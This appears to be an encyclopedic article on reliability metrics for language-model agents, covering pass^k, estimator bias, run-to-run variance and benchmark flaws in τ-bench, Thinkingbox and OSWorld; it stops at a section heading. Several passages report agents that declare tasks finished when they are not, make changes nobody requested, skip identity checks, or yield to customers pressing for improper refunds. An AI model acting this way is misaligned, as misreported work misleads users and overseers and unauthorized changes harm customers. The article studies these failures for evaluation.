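# Reliability metrics for language-model agents: consistency, robustness and safety measures since 2023

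## What a reliable agent is, and what a single success rate leaves out

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to complete multi-step tasks. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code and search the web. Researchers usually rate an agent by its success rate, the share of test tasks it completes. Since 2023, some have argued that this figure leaves out much of what a buyer would want to know. They have proposed also measuring how similar an agent's repeated attempts are, how well it copes with a reworded request or a broken tool, how well its stated confidence predicts its success, and how much damage it does when it fails. "Reliability" has become the usual name for these qualities together, although engineers gave the word a stricter meaning long before.

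### A refund request

Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel her Friday flight and refund her. The agent that answers her is built on a language model, which on its own can only produce text. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies tools, which are functions that look up a booking, cancel it or pay out a refund. When the model writes a call to a tool, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and this loop continues until the conversation ends. Changing the scaffold can change the agent's test score, so the score measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly.

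A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Testing an agent takes many runs, and real customers are slow and expensive, so testers often have a second language model play the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes such a test, with 50 airline tasks and a made-up database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a written policy on refunds, baggage and changes, and the simulated customer receives private instructions about what to ask for. When the conversation ends, a short program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained any facts the customer needed. If the agent writes that a refund is on its way but the database holds no refund, the run fails.

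This way of grading is fast and needs no human judgement, but Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the policy and still pass, for example by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm. Anthropic's sample refund task combines several graders to catch such failures. One checks that the refund went through, and another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the amount within a limit. A third is an LLM judge, a language model that rates the conversation for empathy and clear explanation.

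### What 60% leaves open

Suppose an airline's agent completes 60% of refund requests in single runs, an average that researchers call pass@1. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two very different agents can have the same pass@1. One agent might succeed every time on 60 out of 100 requests and fail every time on the other 40, while another succeeds about 60% of the time on any request. If each request is run five times, the first agent gets all five runs right on 60 requests, and the second does so on about eight (0.6 to the fifth power is 0.078). The airline can learn which 40 requests the first agent fails and route them to staff. It can't do this with the second agent, which may also give opposite answers to two customers in identical circumstances. Rabanser and colleagues consider this a legal risk as well as an embarrassment.

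Consistency is how similar an agent's repeated runs are under the same conditions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, provides an example. On an expense-reimbursement task, the models Opus and Qwen had the same best score, 0.80, but Qwen's scores varied so much between runs that its best one was not reproducible.

The 60% was also measured with one wording of each request and with every tool working. Real customers word the same request in different ways. An update may change the dates a database returns from 2025-01-15 to Jan 15, 2025. The booking system may time out, and a brittle agent may mistake the error for an answer and tell the customer that she has no booking. Robustness is how well performance holds up under such changes. Researchers test it with perturbations, which are deliberate changes that leave the correct result the same, and with fault injection,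 which means making tools fail on purpose. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), groups consistency and robustness under reliability and treats safety separately. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group behind the 60% example, broadened reliability to include two more properties and proposed twelve measures in all.

One of their additions is predictability. An airline could accept a 60% success rate if the agent reported low confidence on the requests it was about to get wrong, because a person could then take those over. But the reported confidence can be misleading. In one of the group's invented examples, an agent's 90%-confidence judgements are correct only 55% of the time. In another, the agent reports roughly 70% for everything, which may match its average accuracy quite well but doesn't show which answers to check.

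The remaining addition is safety, which here means only how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm its failures do. Pass@1 counts a wrongly refused refund and the cancellation of a stranger's booking as one failed run each, although a phone call fixes the first and may not fix the second. An agent can also break a rule in a run that counts as a success. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, but someone else might have guessed the reference.

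These questions would still matter with better models. Rabanser and colleagues grant that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they reply that present agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their argument can be extended, because even a perfect score on τ-bench would establish consistency only for those tasks, with that wording and those tools. It would not test how the agent handles reworded requests or reveal the skipped confirmation that the grader cannot detect.

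### Why the same request can end differently

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so some variation in its output is due to chance. A setting called temperature controls the amount of this variation, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. Yao and colleagues ran their agents at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer's phrasing changed between runs even though the agent's token choices were not random.

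The same prompt can still produce different outputs at temperature 0. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, which changes the order of the sums. A tiny difference can then change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. The environment also adds variation when a web page changes or a tool responds late.

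The combined effect is large enough to obscure differences between agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent configurations on a software-repair benchmark. Pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. A published two-point gain may therefore be due to chance if each agent was run only once.

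### The engineering definition

In software engineering, reliability is the probability that a program operates without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, and IEEE's *Software Reliability* both give essentially this definition. *Software Reliability* adds that software does not wear out but fails when an input triggers a fault already in the code. Lyu allows the period to be measured in program runs instead of hours, which suits an agent that handles one request after another.

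For such an agent the calculation is short. Sort the requests into kinds, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the share of each kind, and let θ₁, θ₂ and so on be the probability that the agent fails on a request of that kind. Then

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + …

R(N) = (1 − θ)^N

where θ is the chance of failure on the next request and R(N) the chance that the next N requests all go well, provided that they arrive independently and nothing else changes. Take invented numbers: the agent fails on 2% of plain refunds and 30% of itinerary changes. If 80% of customers want plain refunds, θ is 7.6%, and ten requests in a row succeed with probability 0.45. Reverse the mix and θ becomes 24.4%, the probability 0.06. The agent is the same in both cases.

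*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to real models. Zhao (2026) reports in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one of that study's reading-comprehension tests and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

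The definition assumes that someone has specified what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will face (engineers call this the operational profile), and under what conditions the reliability claim applies. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are currently ill-defined for agents.

Failure is hard to define because an agent can reach the right result by an unacceptable route, or the wrong result for a good reason. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, on a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor, found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better outcome than the task's designers had foreseen. The grader marked this as a failure. Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

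A general assistant may meet any web page and any instruction, so nobody can list in advance the demands it will face and how frequent each will be. An airline can count the requests in its own logs, so for a narrow agent like an airline's the difficulty looks more practical than fundamental. But the test tasks must then match those counts, and benchmark designers often pick tasks because they are hard. Zhao recalls an old study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused trouble, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. A collection of hard cases may turn up many such faults without showing how often customers run into them.

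Finally, last month's success rate can be out of date if the provider has since updated the model, a programmer has edited the instructions in the scaffold, or the airline has rewritten its policy.

Zhao responds to the same difficulties differently, by keeping the old definition and putting more work into the modelling. The paper's example is a customer-support system that reads account summaries and answers billing questions but cannot act on accounts. Its owner would accept it only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in a billing-dispute conversation were below 2.5%. If the conversations were independent and matched the mix in real use, 119 without a serious failure would be just enough. Rabanser and colleagues also want formal definitions eventually but offer their measures for use in the meantime, so they and Zhao disagree mostly about which should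 come first.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the classical calculation to agents that read hazard statements from the pages of Europe's chemicals regulator. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 calls, but their estimates of its reliability over the next ten requests ranged from 0.69 to 0.995. The 90 calls covered only nine substances, ten times each, and repeated runs of one task are poor evidence of how an agent will do on a different one. Counting by substance instead of by call raised the upper estimate of the failure probability from 3.6% to 33.5%. The researchers also assumed the mix of easy and hard substances, because they had no usage log to take it from.

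### Three grades of evidence

Few people can calculate the classical probability for an agent, so the newer measures have to stand in for it. To test how well they do so, researchers have to examine how the measures relate to operational failures, which are failures of agents doing work for real users. Researchers have offered three grades of evidence for this relationship.

Hindsight mapping, in which someone argues after an incident that a given measure would have revealed the weakness, is the weakest kind of evidence. Rabanser and colleagues did this for three publicised failures and concluded that systematic testing could have identified each vulnerability before release. Such an argument shows that a measure is relevant to something that happened, but it does not use scores taken from those agents beforehand. With twelve measures to choose from, at least one will fit almost any accident.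 The method also considers only failures, so it leaves out agents with equally bad scores that never caused trouble.

In a realism check, people examine failures found in testing and judge whether they could happen in real use. This guards against failures that only an unrealistic simulation could produce, which is a real concern when a language model plays the customer. The check doesn't measure how often a failure would happen, since a reviewer can correctly call it plausible whether it would occur daily or once in 5,000 years.

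Predictive validation means scoring agents first and then showing that the scores forecast failures in later real use. An airline might measure the consistency of twenty agents in January, put them to work, and count mishandled refunds until June. If the inconsistent agents mishandle no more refunds than the others, the measure has failed as a forecast. Neither of the weaker grades tests for this, because neither compares scores taken in advance with a record of later successes and failures. The comparison should also include pass@1, the plain success rate, because a new measure that forecasts no better adds little.

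These studies are hard to carry out. A company that sees a bad score will probably repair the agent or keep it away from customers, so the worst-scoring agents leave no operating record to compare with their scores. Readers can also easily mistake agreement within one dataset for a forecast. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated how often a majority vote among three models should fail, and found that this range overlapped with the range of observed failure rates. They add that both came from the same runs, so the result is a consistency check and not a prediction about new demands. Zhao wants every part of a reliability estimate tested against later operation, and lists validation of the whole method as future work.

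## Succeeding every time: pass^k in τ-bench and Thinkingbox

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") with τ-bench, and later benchmarks have adopted it. It measures the probability that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts. To estimate it, testers must be able to repeat a task exactly and grade every attempt by the same standard, and much of τ-bench's design follows from these requirements.

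### One correct ending for each task

Besides its 50 airline tasks, τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one of them, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop lets customers return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so she can't do both. According to her private instructions, she then prefers whichever option saves her more money and wants to hear both amounts. The run passes only if returning the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages include both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may look things up in any order and phrase its messages in any way.

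The tools enforce some rules. For example, they return an error if the agent enters a payment method that the customer doesn't have on file. Other rules appear only in the policy document. The airline's booking tool doesn't calculate how many bags to charge for, so the agent must work this out using the customer's membership tier and cabin. When Yao and colleagues withheld the policy document, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, where an agent can often rely on common sense.

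The designers tried to write each customer's instructions so that only one final database state was possible. If they had left out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer might have named a different card in each run, and a faultless agent would have failed some runs. To find such gaps, they ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks that it rarely or never solved.

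### All of k attempts, or at least one

Researchers who test code generation had long used a measure with a similar name, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits code generation because a programmer can generate ten candidate programs, run the unit tests on all of them and keep one that passes. An airline can't try a cancellation ten times and keep the best result, because the first attempt can change the customer's booking.

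Suppose an agent succeeds on a given task with probability p, and its runs are independent. Then

pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark's score is the average of these values over all tasks. For k = 1 both reduce to pass@1.

GPT-4o was the best of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024. It completed 61.2% of retail runs and 35.2% of airline runs, an average of 48.2%. Its pass^8 in retail was slightly below 25%.

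That last figure is low, but much higher than it would have been if GPT-4o had succeeded with probability 0.612 on every shop task. Its pass^8 would then have been 0.612 to the eighth power, or 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

The 2% is the probability that the agent would correctly serve eight customers whose tasks were drawn at random from the benchmark. This is the engineers' R(8), or reliability over the next eight requests. Pass^8 is the probability of serving all eight correctly when they bring the same task, averaged over tasks. It can never be lower than R(8), because the average of the eighth powers of the tasks' success rates is at least the eighth power of their average success rate. Using the 25% as the chance of getting through eight varied requests would overestimate that chance more than tenfold.

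R(8) also depends only on pass@1 and the mix of tasks, so calculating it doesn't require pass^k. Pass^k adds information about how failures are spread across tasks.

### Eight successes in ten runs

Nobody knows p, so testers run a task n times and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for the task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. To see where this comes from, imagine choosing k of the n recorded runs at random without choosing any run twice. The formula gives the share of possible choices that contain only successes. Any k different runs are k independent attempts, so each choice has probability p^k of containing only successes, and the average over all choices has an expected value of exactly p^k. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased: if someone repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would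 average out at the true value. The same reasoning gives 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) for pass@k.

For a task with 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten avoids both failures. The more obvious method is to raise the observed success rate to the eighth power, which gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because it puts the observed rate in place of the unknown p.

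The table below shows each method's estimate for an agent with a true success probability of 0.8, for which the correct answer is 16.8%.

| Successes in 10 runs | Probability of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all results | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

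The unbiased estimator is correct on average, but it varies too much for a single estimate to be of much use. In 62% of experiments it is 2.2% or less, and in 11% it is 100%. Its standard deviation is 30 percentage points, almost twice the quantity it estimates. The plug-in method is exact when the agent gets eight successes, but it averages 12 points too high across all possible results.

The noise comes partly from having only ten runs per task. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a p of anywhere from about 49% to 94% (a 95% Wilson interval). Raising p to the eighth power widens this range, so pass^8 could be anywhere between 0.3% and 63%. Averaging over many tasks greatly reduces the noise. If all 115 shop tasks had a success probability of 0.8, the same noise would shift the benchmark's score by only about 2.8 points. Pass^k estimated from so few runs can therefore describe an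 agent's performance on a benchmark, but it can't show whether the agent is dependable on a particular request.

Testers often set n equal to k, which makes the estimate the share of tasks that the agent solved in every run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this share as its direct measure of reliability. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports pass^8 from eight runs in the same way, with a confidence interval from resampling the tasks 10,000 times.

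### Tasks with wrong answers

A task with a faulty answer key can make all of these estimates wrong. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues identified the 24 faulty airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues counted 25 in a separate audit, which they finished before learning of the earlier one (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). In nine of the 25 tasks the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, in eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong.

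Kirgis and colleagues used runs from 13 agents, including ones built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. These numbers imply an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so hardly any agent could pass them consistently.

The true correction may be somewhat smaller. The auditors first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where stronger models did worse than weaker ones. This is a sensible way to find answer keys that reject correct work, but it is less likely to find keys that accept incorrect work, which would inflate the remaining scores.

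Faulty tasks distort measures of consistency in opposite directions. If the answer key is wrong, a good agent fails every run and looks perfectly consistent. If the instructions are ambiguous, the simulated customer may choose differently each time, which makes even a consistent agent look erratic. This would explain why Rabanser and colleagues found higher accuracy for all agents on the 26 sound tasks but no dependable change in consistency.

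Newer benchmarks also need their tasks checked. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which covers ten areas of customer service, reports a manual review of all 580 of its tasks, 101 of which had to be corrected. A person also used the agent's tools to complete selected tasks that every model had failed in every run, to check that they could be solved.

Even with a correct answer key, pass^k counts all failures equally. In 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Kirgis and colleagues used an LLM judge to count how often an agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

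### Thinkingbox

In August 2026, a group led from Microsoft published a much larger test of this type. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a system for running agents against simulated users and business software, and a benchmark of 507 tasks built on it. The tasks come from five settings: an online retailer, a hotel-booking service, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The designers started from confidential records of real support cases and rebuilt them with invented companies, people and data.

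In one task, Daniel Wright, a newly promoted team leader at the bank, has read-only access to an administration panel and wants write access. The bank's policy requires staff to handle such an upgrade as a new access request. In one recorded failure, the agent read this policy but tried to grant the access directly. It received an error because Wright already had access to the panel, and it did not recover.

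A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the user. It opens with the same message in every run and gives other facts only when the agent asks for them. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the company's records, so one attempt can't affect the next. At the end, a program compares the records with the one correct final state. The run fails if any value is wrong, any change is missing or any extra change was made, such as an edit to another customer's account. Thirty tasks also set requirements for the agent's final message. In the other 477, an agent could make the right changes, misreport them to the user and still pass, whereas τ-bench checks that the agent gives customers the facts they need.

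Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The table shows the six models with the highest pass@1, plus GPT-5.2, and leaves out models that the group had trained on similar tasks.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks solved in no run | In 1–19 runs | In all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
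| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 58 | 347 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 84.81% | 11.75% | 77 | 386 | 44 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one percentage point on pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent. It succeeded in every run or failed in every run on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3's results varied from run to run on four fifths of them. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1, though its exact rank means little because the confidence intervals of several models overlap. It ranks second on pass^20, where it is statistically level with Claude Opus 5 and leads GPT-5.4 by 16 points, a gap too large to be due to chance.

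A company could send the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved to staff, but it would need to be more careful with the 231 that the model always solved, because a perfect record over 20 runs doesn't rule out that the agent fails one such request in seven. An agent with an 86% chance of success on a task would still succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

The simulated user also affects these scores. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of its messages, and the models flagged 6.3% as containing an invented or contradictory fact that could matter. Human reviewers agreed with about half of the flags in a sample, so the true share is probably smaller. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% of messages in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 24% with GPT-5.2.

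Such slips matter more for pass^20 than for pass@1, because an agent must succeed in all 20 conversations to pass the task. If 3% of conversations contained a slip, the probability that at least one of 20 did would be 46%. Not every slip makes the agent fail, but as k grows, pass^k depends more on rare errors in the test itself.

### Failures that look finished

Kimi-K3 has a pass@20 of 93.89%, but a company can rely on retries only if somebody notices each failure and can undo it. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by twelve models to see how many would have looked successful to someone without access to the correct final state. In 84.9% of the runs, the agent ended with a message that said the work was done and asked no question. In 80.9%, it had also called at least one tool that changes records, and in 67.2%, it had done both and its last tool call had returned no error.

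Of the failed runs, 77.6% left an incorrect value in some field of the records, 43.3% made a change that nobody had asked for, and 25.4% missed a required change. Every run in the test starts from a fresh copy of the records, but in actual use a second attempt would start from the altered ones. A company could therefore use what pass@20 measures only if it could reliably check the outcome and restore the previous state.

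The 80.9% figure means that a company that relied on clean endings would miss most failures. Li and colleagues do not give the corresponding share for successful runs, so one can't calculate how much a clean ending raises the odds of success. Nearly all successful runs must end cleanly after a change, since most of the tasks require it.

Li and colleagues also sorted failures by type and attributed about 80% to tool errors or failed lookups from which the agent did not recover. They checked for this type first, so a run with both an unrecovered failed lookup and a wrong update was counted only as a lookup failure. The true share of failures that involve a wrong update may therefore be well above the 10% they report.

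### Why the published pass^20 is too high

GPT-5.2 solved 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs, but its published pass^20 is 11.75% because Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimator, which averages (c/20)^20 over the tasks, where c is the number of successful runs for each task. With 20 runs and k = 20, the unbiased estimator gives a task solved 19 times the same score as one never solved, which is zero. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimator to distinguish between models on difficult tasks.

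Under this method, a task with 19 successes in 20 trials contributes 0.95^20, or 36% of a full success. A task with 18 successes contributes 12%, and one with 17 contributes 4%. For GPT-5.2, these contributions add up to nearly 16 extra full successes.

The plug-in method gives partial credit to tasks with near-perfect records, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of 20 successes in a row. Its estimate comes out too high because it also gives full credit to every task with a perfect record, and some of those records were lucky, with a true success probability below 100%. The unbiased method also counts the lucky tasks in full, but it offsets this by giving no credit to the near misses.

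Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same point mathematically. The function p^k curves upwards, so random errors in p raise its average. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and two testers observe 0.85 and 0.95. Their errors cancel in the average rate, but the twentieth powers are 3.9% and 35.8%, which average 19.9% instead of the correct 12.2%. Over all possible results of 20 runs, the plug-in estimate for such a task averages 26.2%, more than twice the true value. Its standard deviation is 30 percentage points, only slightly below the unbiased method's 33.

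The choice of method can change a ranking. Kimi-K3 has a higher published pass^20 than Claude Opus 4.6 (17.60% against 15.53%) because it had more tasks that it solved almost every time, but it solved only 68 tasks every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70. The published table also seems to mix the two methods. The 47.53% for Claude Opus 5 is 241 divided by 507, the share of tasks with perfect records, and the plug-in value would almost certainly be higher. GPT-6 Astra scores 45.6% when counted the same way, so the gap between the two leaders is about 2 points instead of 0.6.

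Testers can make finer distinctions without the bias by choosing a k well below the number of runs. With 20 runs and k = 5, the unbiased estimator gives 75% for 19 successes and 19% for 15 successes.

### More tasks or more runs

All these scores carry two sources of uncertainty. An agent's result varies between runs of one task, and the benchmark contains only some of the tasks that the agent might meet. In November 2026 Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on Thinkingbox, set out a formula that separates the two. For an average success rate over M tasks with N runs each, it reads

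variance = (τ² + E[p(1 − p)] / N) / M

As before, p is the agent's true success probability on a task. τ² (unrelated to the benchmark's name) is the variance of p between tasks, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average run-to-run variance. Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

Suppose, for example, that the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then τ² is 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6. With 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error of the success rate is 6.8 points. Increasing this to 100 runs per task, or 2,000 runs in total, reduces the standard error only to 6.5 points. Using the original 400 runs on 400 different tasks, one run each, reduces it to 2.5 points.

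A tester who treats repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks will claim too much precision. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and estimated a standard error of 7.3 points, but the estimate fell to 2.5 points when they treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks. Tunctürk and colleagues faced the same problem because their 90 calls covered only nine chemical substances.

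Thinkingbox runs every task 20 times. Its published standard errors imply that run-to-run noise makes up at most about 2% of the variance in GPT-6 Astra's success rate and 8% in Kimi-K3's, so more runs per task would barely make either estimate more precise.

Pass^k limits how many tasks a tester can cover with a fixed number of runs, because its unbiased estimator needs at least k runs of every task. Beyond that minimum, adding tasks can still reduce the standard error more than repeating the same ones. With the same even spread of success probabilities, 800 runs give pass^8 a standard error of 3.1 points with 100 tasks run 8 times each, and 3.6 points with 50 tasks run 16 times each.

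The formula assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from all the work the agent might do, but benchmark tasks rarely are. Li and colleagues state that their tasks are not a representative sample of what companies need, and the mix of tasks greatly affects the score. Claude Opus 5 completed 81% of runs for the retailer and 50% for the hotel-booking service. Adding more tasks of the same kinds would shrink the standard error without making the score more accurate for a company with a different mix. If a tester wants to know only how an agent performs on these 507 tasks, the τ² term drops out of the formula, and more runs can make the estimate as precise as needed.

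More runs are also the only way to learn about individual tasks, which a company must do to decide which requests to withhold or whether an update has broken something. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training in Thinkingbox. Its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, but while the rate rose on 291 tasks, it fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes are noise. The 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero on 164 tasks, and chance alone might account for about 25 of those.

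Pass@5 and pass@20 did not differ significantly before and after training, while the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. These results suggest that the trained model could solve few tasks it had been unable to solve before, but succeeded more regularly on those it had sometimes solved.

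## Why repeated runs of one task disagree

Pass^k measures how often repeated runs all succeed but doesn't explain why some fail. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., April 2026) investigates the causes. The agents it tests operate an Ubuntu desktop through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 everyday jobs such as adding page numbers to a document. A program checks the state of the machine at the end of each run.

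In the opening case, an agent built on GPT-5 attempted every task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% every time (pass^10), so it never solved about 22% and had mixed results on about 42%. The researchers considered three explanations: chance, ambiguous instructions, and different plans in different runs. To test each one, they ran every task three times in one setting and three times in another, then compared the results.

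### Two tests on the same tasks

A rise in pass^3 may be luck, so the researchers used two statistical tests that compare each task with itself. McNemar's test looks only at whether the agent solved a task in all three runs. If b tasks became always solved after the change and c tasks ceased to be, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose 30 tasks improved and 10 got worse. The net gain is 20 and χ² is 10, which chance would rarely produce. If 110 improved and 90 got worse, the net gain is again 20, but χ² is only 2.

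Wilcoxon's signed-rank test counts a task that goes from one success in three runs to two, which McNemar's test ignores. Wilcoxon's test calculates the change in each task's number of successes, drops changes of zero, ranks the rest by size, and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses by more than chance would explain.

Neither test measures consistency alone. Wilcoxon's test counts a task that goes from no successes in three runs to one as a gain, although the runs agreed before and disagree afterwards. The gap between pass@1 and pass^3, averaged over tasks, is closer to a measure of consistency. A task that the agent solves in all three runs or in none contributes 0 to that average, a task solved once contributes 1/3, and a task solved twice contributes 2/3. The share of tasks with mixed results is therefore between 1.5 and 3 times the gap.

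### Removing chance

To remove randomness from three open models, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the server's load. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three changes were significant by McNemar's test.

The runs still disagreed, and the remaining gaps imply mixed results on at least 12% of tasks for OpenCUA, 13% for UI-TARS and 19% for Qwen. Because the model's token choices were fixed, these differences presumably began elsewhere, for example with a screenshot taken before a window had finished loading. Making each model also follow one plan, written in advance from the first screenshot, did not help consistently. It brought Qwen back to 21.9%, about where it had started, and left UI-TARS at 16.9%.

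Another experiment added variation by changing the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which should affect the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed.

### Clearer instructions and a simulated user

Other changes had larger effects. In one, GPT-5 rewrote each instruction to add any requirements that the grading program checked but the original omitted. In another, the agents kept the original instructions but could retry up to five times after a failure. They received either only a notice that they had failed or specific feedback from a language model playing the user. The last column below shows the gap in percentage points.

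| Model | Setting | pass@1 | pass^3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original instructions | 57.6% | 45.4% | 12.2 |
| | Clarified instructions | 68.1% | 57.6% | 10.5 |
| | Retries, bare message | 64.5% | 55.7% | 8.8 |
| | Retries, user feedback | 73.0% | 63.2% | 9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original instructions | 70.2% | 61.2% | 9.0 |
| | Clarified instructions | 73.1% | 67.3% | 5.8 |
| | Retries, bare message | 73.2% | 66.8% | 6.4 |
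| | Retries, user feedback | 77.4% | 70.6% | 6.8 |
| Kimi 2.5 | Original instructions | 50.8% | 35.7% | 15.1 |
| | Clarified instructions | 55.5% | 38.2% | 17.3 |
| | Retries, bare message | 62.3% | 49.6% | 12.7 |
| | Retries, user feedback | 72.7% | 63.4% | 9.3 |

Kimi's pass^3 rose from 35.7% to 63.4% with user feedback, the largest gain in the study. Telling the agent only that it had failed produced half of that gain. For GPT-5 and Claude, the same message produced nearly 60% of the gain seen with user feedback. Both kinds of retry depend on someone noticing the failure.

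Both the clarifications and the feedback drew on the grading program. Some only resolved a real ambiguity in the instructions. One instruction asked for Times New Roman as "the default Font", and GPT-5 changed the default in the open document. The simulated user explained that the setting should apply to all future documents, and the second attempt succeeded. In another task, Kimi was asked to add a note to a slide and added a comment, but the grader checked for speaker notes.

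Other clarifications worked around the grader's mistakes or did part of the agent's work. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the grader accepted only three. The rewritten instruction asked for three, and the success rate went from zero to three out of three. In another task, the user asked Claude to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude did so, but the grader was checking a different setting, and the feedback supplied that setting's exact name and value. A third task asked for the researcher Yann LeCun's publication figures. The clarified version included the address of the right profile page, so the agent no longer had to find it.

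To avoid giving away too much in the clarified instructions, the researchers reviewed tasks whose results changed sharply and corrected 25 by hand. The rewriting had made 20 of these impossible and 5 trivial. Because most of the corrections removed obstacles, and the researchers found those obstacles through runs of GPT-5 and Claude, the procedure may slightly favour the clarified instructions.

### How much of the disagreement lies in the test

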